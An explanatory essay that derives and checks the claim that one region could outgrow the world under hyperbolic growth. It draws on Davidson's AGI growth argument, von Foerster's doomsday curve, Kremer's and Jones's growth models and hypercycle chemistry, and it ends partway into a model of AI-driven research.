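# Finite-time divergence between regions in hyperbolic growth models

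## The claim, and the background needed to check it

A country that is slightly ahead when economic growth starts to accelerate could end up producing nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone. Tom Davidson, who works on the economics of advanced AI, makes this case in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). His argument relies on growth models in which an economy grows faster the larger it is. If two economies follow the same growth law of this kind, the larger one pulls away. In the pure form of the model, its share of their combined output tends to one by a finite date, which is called finite-time divergence.

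In these models, a region can be a country, a bloc of allies, or a single company, provided that its growth depends on its own output. The leader is the region ahead on the growth path, and the follower is the region behind.

Davidson's interest in the question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Military dominance is the obvious way to get one. Outgrowing every other country economically would be another, and it would break no international norm. Davidson considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop it.

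### The argument in its simplest form

Suppose that countries neither trade nor copy one another's technology, and that each has been doubling its output roughly every 30 years. Then artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which here means AI that can take over physical as well as cognitive work. AGI lets a country use extra output to manufacture extra workers, which it cannot do today. The country spends output on chips and robots, which do the work of people and so add to output. Davidson expects this loop, together with the feedback loops that economies already have, to make the growth rate rise over time. A country with more output is further along this path, so it grows faster.

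A footnote to the Forethought essay shows how this affects a modest lead, with the leader's output 50 percent larger than the follower's. At 3 percent growth, the follower needs about 14 years to reach the leader's current level. If both move along the same growth path, the follower stays 14 years behind, but output grows by a larger factor in those 14 years as growth speeds up. Once output doubles every two years, it doubles seven times in 14 years, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the follower, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

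This calculation requires only a lag that persists and a doubling time that shrinks to a small fraction of the lag. No quantity in it goes to infinity. Davidson thinks cognitive labor and physical infrastructure could both double in weeks at the limits of technology, which would be far faster than the calculation requires. That is a guess about a distant state of technology, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

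Davidson calls the Forethought essay speculative and holds its conclusions lightly. If countries trade, the argument also requires the leader or its bloc to start with more than half of world output. Davidson is fairly convinced by the objection from diffusion, the spread of the leader's technology to the follower by sale, publication, copying or theft. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country, the United States or China, likely could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. Davidson does not know whether any country would make that effort, but thinks the most likely version is a coalition of the United States and its allies that extends the present export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries.

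### Exponential and superexponential growth

An economy's growth rate is the percentage by which its output rises in a year. Its doubling time is how long output takes to double at that rate, which is roughly 70 divided by the percentage, or about 23 years at 3 percent. Growth is exponential if the rate stays constant, so every doubling takes the same time, and superexponential if the rate keeps rising, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

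The Forethought essay uses the American and British economies, whose outputs have a ratio of about eight to one, to show why the difference matters. The table below follows two economies that start at that ratio for 30 years. In the exponential case, both grow at a steady 3 percent a year. In the accelerating case, each economy's growth rate is proportional to its own output, with the constant chosen so that the leader also starts at 3 percent. The follower, an eighth the size, starts at just under 0.4 percent.

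| Year | Leader, exponential | Follower, exponential | Ratio | Leader, accelerating | Follower, accelerating | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.00 | 8 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 1.35 | 8 | 11.4 | 1.04 | 11 |
| 20 | 14.6 | 1.82 | 8 | 20.0 | 1.08 | 18.5 |
| 30 | 19.7 | 2.46 | 8 | 80.0 | 1.13 | 71 |

Most of the divergence comes late. After 20 years of acceleration, the leader is growing at 7.5 percent a year and the ratio has a little more than doubled. Over the next ten years, the leader's growth rate rises to 30 percent a year and the ratio nearly quadruples.

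Acceleration alone does not drive the two economies in the table apart. If both regions got the same technology in the same years, and their growth rates therefore rose together from 3 to 30 percent, the ratio would stay at eight. The gap widens only because each region's growth rate depends on its own output. Anyone who argues that the leader will outgrow everyone because AI will accelerate growth has to defend that dependence separately. There is little support for it today, since small countries do not grow more slowly in proportion to their size.

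The historical evidence for acceleration is stronger for the world as a whole. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021, published by Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) traces gross world product, the number of people in the world times their average income, over 10,000 years. The growth rate of gross world product took thousands of years to climb from 0.03 percent to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. In the richest economies, however, output per person has grown at a steady 2 percent or so a year since about 1900. Davidson gives weight to both trends, relying more on the recent one for near-term forecasts, because its data are better, and increasingly on the long one for more distant dates.

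The same report defines "explosive" growth as more than 30 percent a year, which doubles output in less than three years. Recent American growth is far slower. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts the annual rate at 4.3 percent for the third quarter, after 2.2 percent in the second.

### Rival inputs and nonrival ideas

Ideas link an economy's size to its growth rate. Most inputs to production are rival, so one use excludes another. A machine, an hour of labor or a unit of electricity used in Texas cannot also be used in Guangdong. Ideas are nonrival. Any number of factories can use the same chip design at once without leaving less of it for the others.

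An economy with a hundred factories can double its output by building and staffing a hundred more. This doubles its rival inputs, the factories and workers, but it doesn't have to invent its products again. If it also funds more research that makes every factory 10 percent more productive, output rises to 2.2 times its original level. Economists call this increasing returns, because output grows more than in proportion to the inputs when ideas grow with them. Part of the extra output then goes back into inputs and research, so growth can accelerate.

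Whether growth accelerates depends on which inputs an economy can increase by investing its output. Economists call such inputs accumulable. In Davidson's account, people were one of these inputs for most of history. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This feedback loop broke in the leading economies in the late nineteenth century, when families had fewer children as incomes rose, and growth there settled at a steady rate. AI that could substitute for workers and researchers would restore the loop, with machines taking the role of the additional people.

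Nonrival ideas also make the two-region claim fragile, because an idea that one region has paid for can raise output in every region that gets hold of it. Another essay from Open Philanthropy describes how quickly a new idea can spread, and adds that a larger global economy has more capacity to innovate and may double even faster. This effect depends on the size of the world economy. If ideas cross borders freely, every region draws on the research of all the others, and a large region gets new ideas no faster than its neighbors. Davidson's simplest case avoids this difficulty by assuming there is no copying, so each region has only the ideas it produced itself.

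### Hyperbolic growth and the date that passed

The best-known model of hyperbolic growth describes population rather than output. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, explains the model's starting point by comparing people with bacteria, which grow exponentially in ideal conditions, doubling every few hours. People have an advantage because they can think. The three researchers supposed that people who communicate can act together against natural hazards, and that a larger population would do this better, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

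They tested the idea on 24 estimates of world population between the year 0 and 1958. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, summarizes the result, the best fit had a growth rate almost exactly proportional to population. In general form the law is

growth rate = k × (size)^ε

where k is a constant and ε (epsilon) is the growth exponent. When ε is zero, size drops out and growth is exponential. When ε is positive, growth is hyperbolic. The population fit put ε close to 1, the value behind the accelerating columns of the table.

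With an exponent of 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The leader in the table takes just under 17 years to double its output the first time, a little over 8 the second and a little over 4 the third. All the doubling times together add up to 33⅓ years. At that date, called the blow-up time, output in the equation becomes infinite. Some superexponential growth has no blow-up time. If the growth rate rose by one percentage point every decade, for example, output would still be finite at every date.

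For world population, the fitted blow-up time fell in late 2026, with an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The curve did well for a long time. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and according to Willms, population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the paper and the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the divergence between population and the curve to around 2000. By 2020 the fitted curve gave about 27 billion people, when the actual population was below 8 billion.

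Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads von Foerster's paper as tongue-in-cheek and finds in its discussion section an expectation that social, biological or ecological limits would hold the population in check, so the failure of the prediction would not have surprised him. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the lack of finite resources in the model. Davidson describes a fall in birth rates as incomes rose, which seems the better explanation because people began to have smaller families without any general famine to force them. On either explanation, the equation had no term for what changed, and its good fit over two thousand years did not indicate that the change was coming.

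A model must fail by its blow-up date, but it can fail decades sooner, as it did here. The same caution applies to a similar curve through gross world product since 10,000 BCE, which Davidson reports as reaching infinity by 2047. It also applies to the newest use of the equation. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) note that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about AI software, in which better AI does more of the research that improves AI. They add that its proponents treat the infinity as the point where the model breaks down, not as a forecast.

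For two regions this changes what the mathematics can establish. That the leader's share tends to one at the blow-up time is a fact about the equation, and no real economy will reach that time. The leader's actual share depends on how far the gap has opened when the growth law stops holding. A good fit to past data cannot settle that, so a checker has to look at the mechanism, in this order:

1. Does each region's growth rate rise with its own output, and how steeply?
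2. Can a region turn extra output into extra research effort, or does the supply of human researchers hold it back?
3. Does additional research effort yield enough new technology to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas?
4. How large a head start does the leader need, and does it have to be ahead of one rival or of everyone else combined?
5. How far can growth accelerate before physical limits stop it, and what happens to the lead after that?
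6. How quickly can the follower copy what the leader has discovered, and what would it cost the leader to prevent this?

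## Set up and solve the two-region model

Suppose that each region's growth rate does rise with its own output, and that the two regions neither trade nor copy each other's technology. They follow the same growth law and differ only in how much they produce at the start. Write Y₁ for the leader's output and Y₂ for the follower's. In each region,

dY/dt = k × Y^(1+ε)

where dY/dt is the amount by which output rises per year. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth law in its earlier form, a growth rate of k × Y^ε. The constant k stands for everything other than size that affects growth, such as the fraction of output that a region invests. The growth exponent ε depends on how research responds to extra effort. For now it can be any positive number.

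### One region on its own

Solving the equation takes two steps. First, divide both sides by Y^(1+ε), which leaves only k on the right. Then notice that the left side, multiplied by −ε, is the rate of change of Y^(−ε). So

d/dt of Y^(−ε) = −εk

Output climbs ever more steeply, but Y^(−ε) falls in a straight line, losing εk every year:

Y(t)^(−ε) = Y(0)^(−ε) − εkt

When the right side reaches zero, output is infinite. If g₀ is the initial growth rate, k × Y(0)^ε, this happens at the blow-up time

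T = 1 / (ε × g₀)

and output at any earlier date is

Y(t) = Y(0) × (1 − t/T)^(−1/ε)

The growth rate at time t is 1 / (ε × (T − t)), so it depends only on ε and the time left until T. When ε = 1, the solution is Y(t) = Y(0) / (1 − k × Y(0) × t), the curve used in the Forethought essay's charts of accelerating growth.

### Adding the second region

Both regions lose the same amount of Y^(−ε) each year, so the difference between them never changes:

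Y₂^(−ε) − Y₁^(−ε) = constant

Y^(−ε) is proportional to the time a region has left before its blow-up. The leader starts with less time left, and the constant difference means that it stays ahead by the same number of years throughout. Write T₁ and T₂ for the two blow-up times. The ratio of outputs is then

Y₁/Y₂ = ((T₂ − t) / (T₁ − t))^(1/ε)

As t approaches T₁, the denominator goes to zero while the numerator goes to T₂ − T₁, which is positive. The ratio therefore goes to infinity, and the leader's share of combined output tends to one. The follower's output is still finite at T₁ because it does not blow up until T₂.

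The same result has a form without any dates in it, which is often more useful. Let R₀ be the initial ratio of outputs, R the ratio later on, and M the factor by which the leader has grown in between. Rearranging the conserved quantity gives

R^ε − 1 = (R₀^ε − 1) × M^ε

With ε equal to 1, the leader's percentage lead grows in proportion to its output. A lead of 10 percent becomes 20 percent when the leader's output doubles, 40 percent when it doubles again, and 100 percent when it reaches ten times its starting level.

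### A ten percent head start

In this example, ε is 1, initial outputs are 1.1 and 1.0, and the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year. The follower therefore starts at 2.7 percent. The leader's blow-up time is 1/0.03, or 33.3 years, and the follower's is 36.7 years. The table gives instantaneous growth rates, expressed per year.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share |
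|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.38 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 53.3% |
| 20 | 2.75 | 2.20 | 7.5% | 6.0% | 55.6% |
| 26.7 | 5.50 | 3.67 | 15% | 10% | 60% |
| 31.7 | 22.0 | 7.33 | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| 32.9 | 88.0 | 9.78 | 240% | 27% | 90% |
| 33.3 (12 days before blow-up) | 1,078 | 10.9 | 2,940% | 30% | 99% |

The leader takes 26.7 years to go from 52 to 60 percent of combined output, a little over six more to reach 90 percent, and less than five months after that to reach 99 percent. At that point its output is doubling in about six days. Davidson guesses that output might be able to double in weeks at the limits of technology, which is slower than this, so a region with a lead this small would probably stop growing hyperbolically before it reached 99 percent.

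By the leader's blow-up time, the follower's output has grown elevenfold and its growth rate has reached 30 percent a year, the threshold for what Davidson calls explosive growth. The follower's inhabitants could be far richer than at the start and still produce a negligible share of total output.

A smaller ε delays all of this. The next table keeps the 10 percent head start and the leader's initial 3 percent growth rate and changes only the exponent.

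| | ε = 1 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's blow-up time | 33.3 years | 66.7 years | 133.3 years |
| Leader's share reaches 60% | 26.7 years | 52.2 years | 103.2 years |
| Leader's share reaches 90% | 32.9 years | 65.0 years | 128.9 years |
| Leader's share reaches 99% | 12 days before blow-up | 4 months before | 18 months before |
| Leader's share after growing 10-fold | 67% | 57% | 54% |
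| Leader's share after growing 100-fold | 92% | 69% | 57% |
| Leader's share after growing 1,000-fold | 99% | 87% | 62% |
| Follower's growth by the leader's blow-up time | 11-fold | 462-fold | 3.3 million-fold |

The delay matters less than the amount of growth the leader needs. To reach 99 percent of combined output, it has to grow about 980-fold when ε is 1, 34,000-fold when ε is 1/2, and 64 million-fold when ε is 1/4. All three cases have a blow-up time, and the leader's share tends to one in each. But if an economy can only grow a thousandfold before something stops it, the leader ends up with about 99 percent of combined output when ε is 1 and about 62 percent when ε is 1/4. Predicting the split therefore requires knowing ε as well as knowing that growth is hyperbolic.

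### The general form: one path and a time lag

In the example, the follower's blow-up comes three years and four months after the leader's. The time lag τ, which is the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level, has this same value throughout. At year 26.7, for instance, the follower produces 3.67, as the leader did at year 23.3.

As with the 14-year lag in the Forethought footnote, the ratio of outputs is the factor by which the leader has grown during the lag:

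Y₁/Y₂ = exp(the leader's growth rate, summed over the last τ years)

The sum is an integral equal to τ times the average growth rate over that period. The formula holds for any two regions that follow the same path with a fixed lag, whether or not that path is hyperbolic.

The strong claim, that the leader's share tends to one, holds only if the sum grows without limit. With a fixed lag, that requires the growth rate to rise without bound. If growth accelerates and then levels off, the ratio settles at a finite value, though perhaps a very large one. For the lag in the example, steady growth of 138 percent a year, which doubles output every six months, would hold the leader's share at 99 percent. Under pure hyperbolic growth, the rate must be far higher by the time the share reaches 99 percent, because growth spends so little time at the rates just below.

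Without a blow-up time, the leader's share can take a very long time to reach 99 percent. With the same lag, it takes more than 1,300 years if the growth rate starts at 3 percent and rises by one percentage point every decade.

Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on the growth of AI capability, gives a general test for blow-up. The time a quantity needs to climb a small step is the size of the step divided by the speed at that level. The quantity blows up if the times for all the steps up to infinity add up to a finite number. This happens when the speed is k × Y^(1+ε) with a positive ε, but not when it is Y × log(Y), even though that law also produces superexponential growth. Two regions following the second law would diverge, and the leader's share would tend to one but would not reach it in finite time.

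Growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date is easy to overlook because it does not arise among power laws. Schuster, in *Recycling and growth in early evolution and today*, treats exponential growth as the borderline beyond which a curve reaches infinity at a finite date, but Ord's example is an exception. Ord considers the range of such exceptions narrow in continuous models, but it is considerably wider once production delays are included. The differential equation assumes that extra output starts producing more output immediately. In reality, someone has to build the factory or train the next AI system first. If every round of this process takes at least some fixed minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date, so output cannot reach infinity by then, however much each round adds.

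Such delays remove the finite date, but the regions still diverge. Suppose ε equals 1 and each region reinvests in rounds of fixed length. Once growth is fast, each region's output after a round is roughly proportional to the square of its output before, so the ratio between the regions is also roughly squared. A ratio of 3 becomes about 9, then 81, then more than 6,000.

### When the shares stay put or converge

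When ε is zero, the lag formula gives exp(k × τ), a constant, so the shares stay where they started.

When ε is negative, a region's growth rate falls as it gets larger. With ε equal to −1/2, the square root of output rises linearly, at the same rate in both regions. The difference between the two square roots stays constant, as before, but both are rising, so their ratio approaches 1. If the regions start at 1.1 and 1.0 and the leader initially grows at 3 percent a year, the leader's share falls from 52.4 to 50.9 percent after a century. The absolute gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25 over the same period, which is a reason to state any claim about convergence in shares or ratios.

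Chemists have observed growth close to this kind in molecules that copy themselves. Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) describe the mechanism in *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*. A molecule is the template for its copy, but the two tend to stick together and cannot replicate until they separate. When there are more copies, a larger share of them is stuck in pairs. A rare type therefore grows faster per molecule than a common one, and the types coexist, an outcome known in this literature as "survival of everybody".

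Meszéna and Szathmáry add that the rare type has this advantage only if each type's growth depends on its own numbers. If all the types stick to one another equally, each type's growth depends on the total, and the type that copies itself fastest wins. In the economic counterpart, ideas cross borders freely, and neither a positive nor a negative ε would change the regions' shares.

### Precedents in economics and chemistry

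Growth economists reached a version of the two-region result forty years ago. Romer (1986), in *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth*, replaced ordinary capital with knowledge and assumed that each addition to the stock of knowledge raises output by more than the last. One worked example treats each country as a closed economy that exchanges neither goods nor knowledge with the others. The country with the smaller stock of knowledge always grows more slowly, so the ratios between the countries rise forever and the absolute gaps go to infinity. In the standard models of the time, a poorer country would instead grow faster and catch up, because capital had diminishing returns.

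In Romer's model, however, neither country's stock of knowledge ever blows up. Research has diminishing returns, so doubling its inputs less than doubles the new knowledge. This puts an upper bound on the growth rate of knowledge, which both countries approach. The lag formula implies, though Romer does not say so, that the ratio of the two stocks of knowledge rises towards a limit of exp(upper bound × τ). Romer's model is therefore a precedent for large countries always growing faster than small ones, but not for a share that tends to one.

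The acceleration in Romer's example also requires people to keep valuing extra consumption as they get richer, so that saving in order to consume more later remains worthwhile. The two-region equation includes this behavior only implicitly, through k.

In a variant of Romer's model, the countries are not isolated. Knowledge is embodied in machines and skilled people, both of which can move freely, and some of its benefits cross the border, though they are weaker abroad than at home. The countries can still diverge, and the smaller one may even shrink as its capital and skilled workers leave for the larger one. Isolation is therefore not strictly necessary for divergence, though Romer warns against taking this kind of model too literally.

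Romer's historical evidence supports acceleration better than it supports a permanent leader. He tracks productivity growth in whichever country had the highest output per hour worked. It was about zero in the Netherlands between 1700 and 1785, 0.5 and then 1.4 percent a year in the United Kingdom up to 1890, and 2.3 percent in the United States from then until 1979. But the leader changed twice, and one region can never overtake another if both follow the same growth law. Something outside the law must have caused the changes, whether differences in k, new resources or copying. Romer also measures output per hour, whereas growth in the two-region model depends on total output.

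Trade can produce divergence as well as prevent it. In Krugman's (1981) two-country model, from *Trade, accumulation, and uneven development*, manufacturing has increasing returns and agriculture does not. A small head start grows because the country with slightly more industrial capital produces manufactures more cheaply, earns higher profits and reinvests them, and its exports crowd out industry in the other country. Krugman assumed the increasing returns directly, whereas 河野 (2000), in *マーシャル的外部性と南北不均等発展*, a Japanese paper on uneven development between North and South, reworked the model so that each firm faces decreasing returns and the increasing returns come from benefits that firms confer on one another. This is a precedent for a small head start growing, but the mechanism differs from that of two isolated regions because the leader gains at the follower's expense through the market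 for manufactures.

The closest mathematical match comes from research on the origin of life. In the 1970s, the chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster developed the theory of the hypercycle, most fully in *The Hypercycle*. A hypercycle is a ring of self-copying molecules in which each kind helps to produce the next, and the last helps to produce the first. Making more of a molecule requires both the molecule itself and its helper, so in the simplest case growth rises with the square of the concentration, which gives the two-region equation with ε = 1.

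*Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) describes competition between several hypercycles. Each grows at a speed of q × C², where C is its concentration and q is a constant that plays the role of k, while a steady outflow keeps the total concentration fixed. One hypercycle soon takes over. After that, even a newcomer with a much higher q has little chance, which is why this is called "once-for-ever" selection. For example, if the newcomer's q is ten times higher but it is a thousand times rarer, its proportional growth rate before outflow is only a hundredth of the incumbent's.

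Early in the competition, when the concentrations are comparable, q decides the winner, and k plays the same role for regions. Output does not appear in the formula T = 1/(ε × g₀), so if two regions have the same ε but different values of k, the one that grows faster today blows up first, even if it is smaller. If the follower in the 1.1 to 1.0 example has a k that is 15 percent higher, perhaps because it invests more, it starts at 3.14 percent growth against the leader's 3 percent, overtakes after 22 years and blows up after 31.9, a year and a half before the original leader. The region with higher output stays ahead only if its rival's k is not high enough to offset the difference in output.

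Chemistry does not supply a precedent for the finite date, though. Schuster and Stadler (2007), in *Early Replicons*, derive an equation for the shares of competing replicators whose growth laws have the same power. Carried over to two regions, with s for the leader's share and Y for combined output, it reads

ds/dt = s × (1 − s) × k × Y^ε × (s^ε − (1 − s)^ε)

Combined output appears only in the factor Y^ε, which sets the speed of the competition but doesn't affect which region wins. In a reactor that holds the total constant, the winner's share approaches one but would take infinite time to reach it. In the economic model, combined output goes to infinity, which speeds up the competition so much that the same process takes only a finite time.

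Researchers disagree about how well real molecules fit the theory. Eigen told Web of Stories that experiments on virus RNA replication had shown hyperbolic rather than exponential growth, and he called the hypercycle a proven system. Szostak and colleagues wrote that no experiment had yet demonstrated a hypercycle, since the cooperating RNA network reported in 2012 was not strictly one. The winner-take-all result is mathematically sound either way, but hypercycles are not a well-documented natural example of it.

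### Two common misreadings

The blow-up time is only a restatement of two inputs, ε and the current growth rate, though people often read it as a forecast. It changes a great deal when either input changes. With ε equal to 1, American growth in the third quarter of 2026 would put the blow-up 23 years away, and growth in the second quarter would put it 45 years away. Halving ε would double both times.

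Ord defends such models more modestly. Exponential growth often describes the early part of a process well even if the process later levels off, and hyperbolic growth can do the same. It may hold only briefly and still cover an enormous range of levels. For a two-region claim, that range matters more than the date, because ε, the head start, and the factor by which the leader grows before the law fails together determine the share.

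The other mistake is to expect the leader's share to show early signs of the divergence. After 20 of the 33 years in the example, it has risen by three percentage points. Schuster and Stadler compare two replicators that start as one part in a thousand of the material in a closed vessel and take the same time to convert half of it. The first grows in proportion to its concentration, and the second in proportion to the square of its concentration. By their numbers, after nine-tenths of that time the first makes up about a third of the material and the second only about 1 percent.

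A stable share is therefore only weak evidence against divergence, and it doesn't support divergence either, because two exponential economies would also have a stable share. Growth rates give slightly earlier evidence. In the example they differ by 0.3 percentage points at the start and by 1.5 points after 20 years. American growth changed by more than 1.5 points between two consecutive quarters of 2026, so an observer would need many years of data to detect even the later difference. The observer would then have to rule out ordinary causes, such as a higher rate of investment.

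## Decide whether research effort can grow with output

The American economy is eight times the size of the British economy but does not grow eight times as fast. One reason is that Britain can use most of what Americans invent. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, makes this point with Belgium and Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire, but it had access to technologies that at least as many people had invented. The other reason would apply even if ideas never crossed borders. People do the research, and a rich country cannot use its extra output to produce more people.

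Only the second reason matters for two regions that copy nothing from each other. We can check whether it applies by writing down how research effort becomes technology, then asking what the effort consists of and whether output can buy more of it.

### The idea production function

Growth economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones, now at Stanford, introduced in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

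dA/dt = c × E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, which determines how much output an economy gets from given machines and labor, and dA/dt is how much A rises per year. E is research effort, the amount of research labor. The constant c covers whatever else makes researchers productive.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much new technology in a year. If λ is 1/2, they produce only 41 percent more, because some of them are doing the same things at the same time. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A makes its effect easier to see:

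growth rate of A = c × E^λ × A^(−β)

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers keeps technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is 1, the growth rate they achieve halves each time technology doubles. (Some papers write φ in place of 1 − β.)

If β is positive and research effort is fixed, technology follows the two-region equation with a negative growth exponent, −β, so two isolated regions with the same effort converge. Growth can speed up only if effort rises.

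### The preindustrial past: output fed people

In Kremer's simplest model, research effort is the whole population. Each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, and ideas do not get harder to find. In the notation above, λ is 1 and β is 0, so technology's growth rate is proportional to population.

The other half of the model comes from Malthus. Population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below, so income always returns to that level. Better technology therefore eventually raises population rather than income per person. Fixed land limits the increase, but even if land accounts for a third of production, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, a 10 percent improvement in technology supports 33 percent more people.

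Those people have more ideas, which completes the feedback loop. Population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size. Since income per person stays constant, output is proportional to population and follows the same law, with ε equal to 1. This provides an economic mechanism for von Foerster's fitted curve.

The loop keeps accelerating even if ideas get harder to find. In the general version of the model, the growth exponent ε is λ minus β times land's share of production. If λ and β are both 1 and land's share is a third, ε is still 2/3. Kremer also estimated the exponent directly from world population data and got four estimates ranging from 0.9 to 1.4, which he advises treating with caution. The acceleration itself is much clearer. Population grew by less than 0.00073 percent a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent a year from then to year 1, and by 0.073 percent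 a year from year 1 to 1600.

Kremer also found something close to a real test of the two-region model. Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Kremer assumed all four started with the same technology and population density, so a region with more land had more people. He then chose the model's one free constant to match the Old World's density in 1500 and calculated the densities of the other three regions.

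| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 (millions) | People per km² | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

According to Kremer, the regions' technology levels in 1500 ranked in the same order as their land areas. The Americas had cities, agriculture and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. If size had no effect, the chance of four regions falling in this order would be one in 24.

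The model correctly predicts that the Old World's population lead over the Americas would grow, but it overstates by how much. If the regions started with equal population density, as Kremer assumes, the Old World began with 2.2 times the population of the Americas. By 1500 it had 29 times as many people, while the model's figures imply about 190 times. Other estimates of the American population are higher than the one in the table, which would widen the discrepancy. Kremer suggests that it may come from differences in land quality and in the date of separation, and from faults in the simple research equation. The case supports the claim that isolated regions with a head start increase their lead, but it is weak evidence for ε = 1 because it rests on four regions and one fitted constant.

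The loop ended because there is a limit to how fast population can grow. As population grew, technology improved faster, until births could no longer keep up and income per person began to rise. Kremer lists several likely reasons why families then had fewer children, including longer education and higher wages, which make the time spent raising a child more costly. World population growth peaked at about 2 percent a year in the 1960s.

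### The modern case: output does not buy researchers

In the first growth models built on nonrival ideas, from around 1990, β was zero and research effort consisted only of researchers. These models implied that growth should speed up whenever the number of researchers rises. In a companion article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Jones (1995) pointed out that the number of scientists and engineers in research had grown exponentially while economic growth rates stayed flat.

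Jones resolved the conflict by making β positive. Technology can then grow at a steady rate only if E^λ rises as fast as A^β, so that more effort exactly offsets harder ideas. This requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r. If r is 1/3 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, technology grows by a third of a percent a year in the long run. Output does not appear on the right-hand side, because in the long run effort grows only with the population.

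A rich region can still move people from other work into research and educate them for longer. Both have contributed to growth in the United States, where output per person has grown by 2 percent a year since the 1950s. As a rough breakdown, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes 0.7 percentage points of this to the rising share of people in research, 0.5 to education, 0.3 to better use of people's talents and other resources, 0.2 to a larger share of the population in work, and 0.3 to population growth. The split between research share and population growth depends on an assumed r of 1/3.

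Everything in that list except population growth has a ceiling. The share of workers doing research cannot exceed 100 percent, and years of schooling in the United States leveled off for people educated since the 1990s. A country that raises its research share grows faster for a time, then returns to the old growth rate at a higher level of income, though the return can be slow. If growth starts at 2 percent and the long-run rate is 1 percent, Jones calculates that growth takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate when β is 3 and about two centuries when β is 0.2. So a few decades of faster growth after a country raises its research share do not show that growth depends on output.

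Jones notes that better education could replace population growth indefinitely only if people whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill learned twice as much per hour of study. There is essentially no evidence that they do.

If two isolated regions have populations that grow at the same rate, but one is twice the size of the other, the larger has more researchers. In the long run, its technology is also better by a constant factor of 2^r, or 26 percent if r is 1/3. A region that starts with better technology but has no more researchers than its rival loses its lead over time, because new ideas are harder for it to find. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, states the general result that population size affects the level of income but not its long-run growth rate.

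Some economists proposed an alternative in which a larger population develops more kinds of products, so the number of researchers per product stays constant. Growth then depends on the share of people in research, so a region with a permanently higher share would grow permanently faster. Jones showed that this result holds only if the number of products rises exactly in proportion to population. Even then, the regions would diverge exponentially rather than in finite time.

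Output can buy machines, but machines alone do not change whether research effort can grow with output. Doubling a factory's machines without adding workers does not double its production. In the American data, capital has grown only in step with output, so in Jones's breakdown of growth it contributed nothing beyond what other causes had already produced.

If anything, the modern link between output and the number of researchers is negative. Women in high-income countries now have fewer than two children on average, according to an abstract in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. If world population shrinks as a result, living standards in the standard models eventually stop rising.

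### AI labor: output buys research effort

AI that can do research changes what effort consists of. Its amount is then

E = C × A

where C is the compute devoted to research, meaning the computing hardware at work on it, and A is software efficiency, the amount of research labor that each unit of compute delivers. A region can raise C by buying chips. It can raise A by finding a way to run the same AI researcher on half the hardware, which doubles the number of researchers without any new chips. This version leaves out human researchers altogether and assumes that AI does the work as well as they do.

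Substituting C × A for E in the idea production function gives

dA/dt = c × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = c × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, C^λ is a constant, and

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β)

This is the two-region equation with software efficiency in place of output and a growth exponent of λ − β. Better software supplies more researchers, which adds λ to the exponent, but it also leaves harder ideas to find, which subtracts β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r is above 1.

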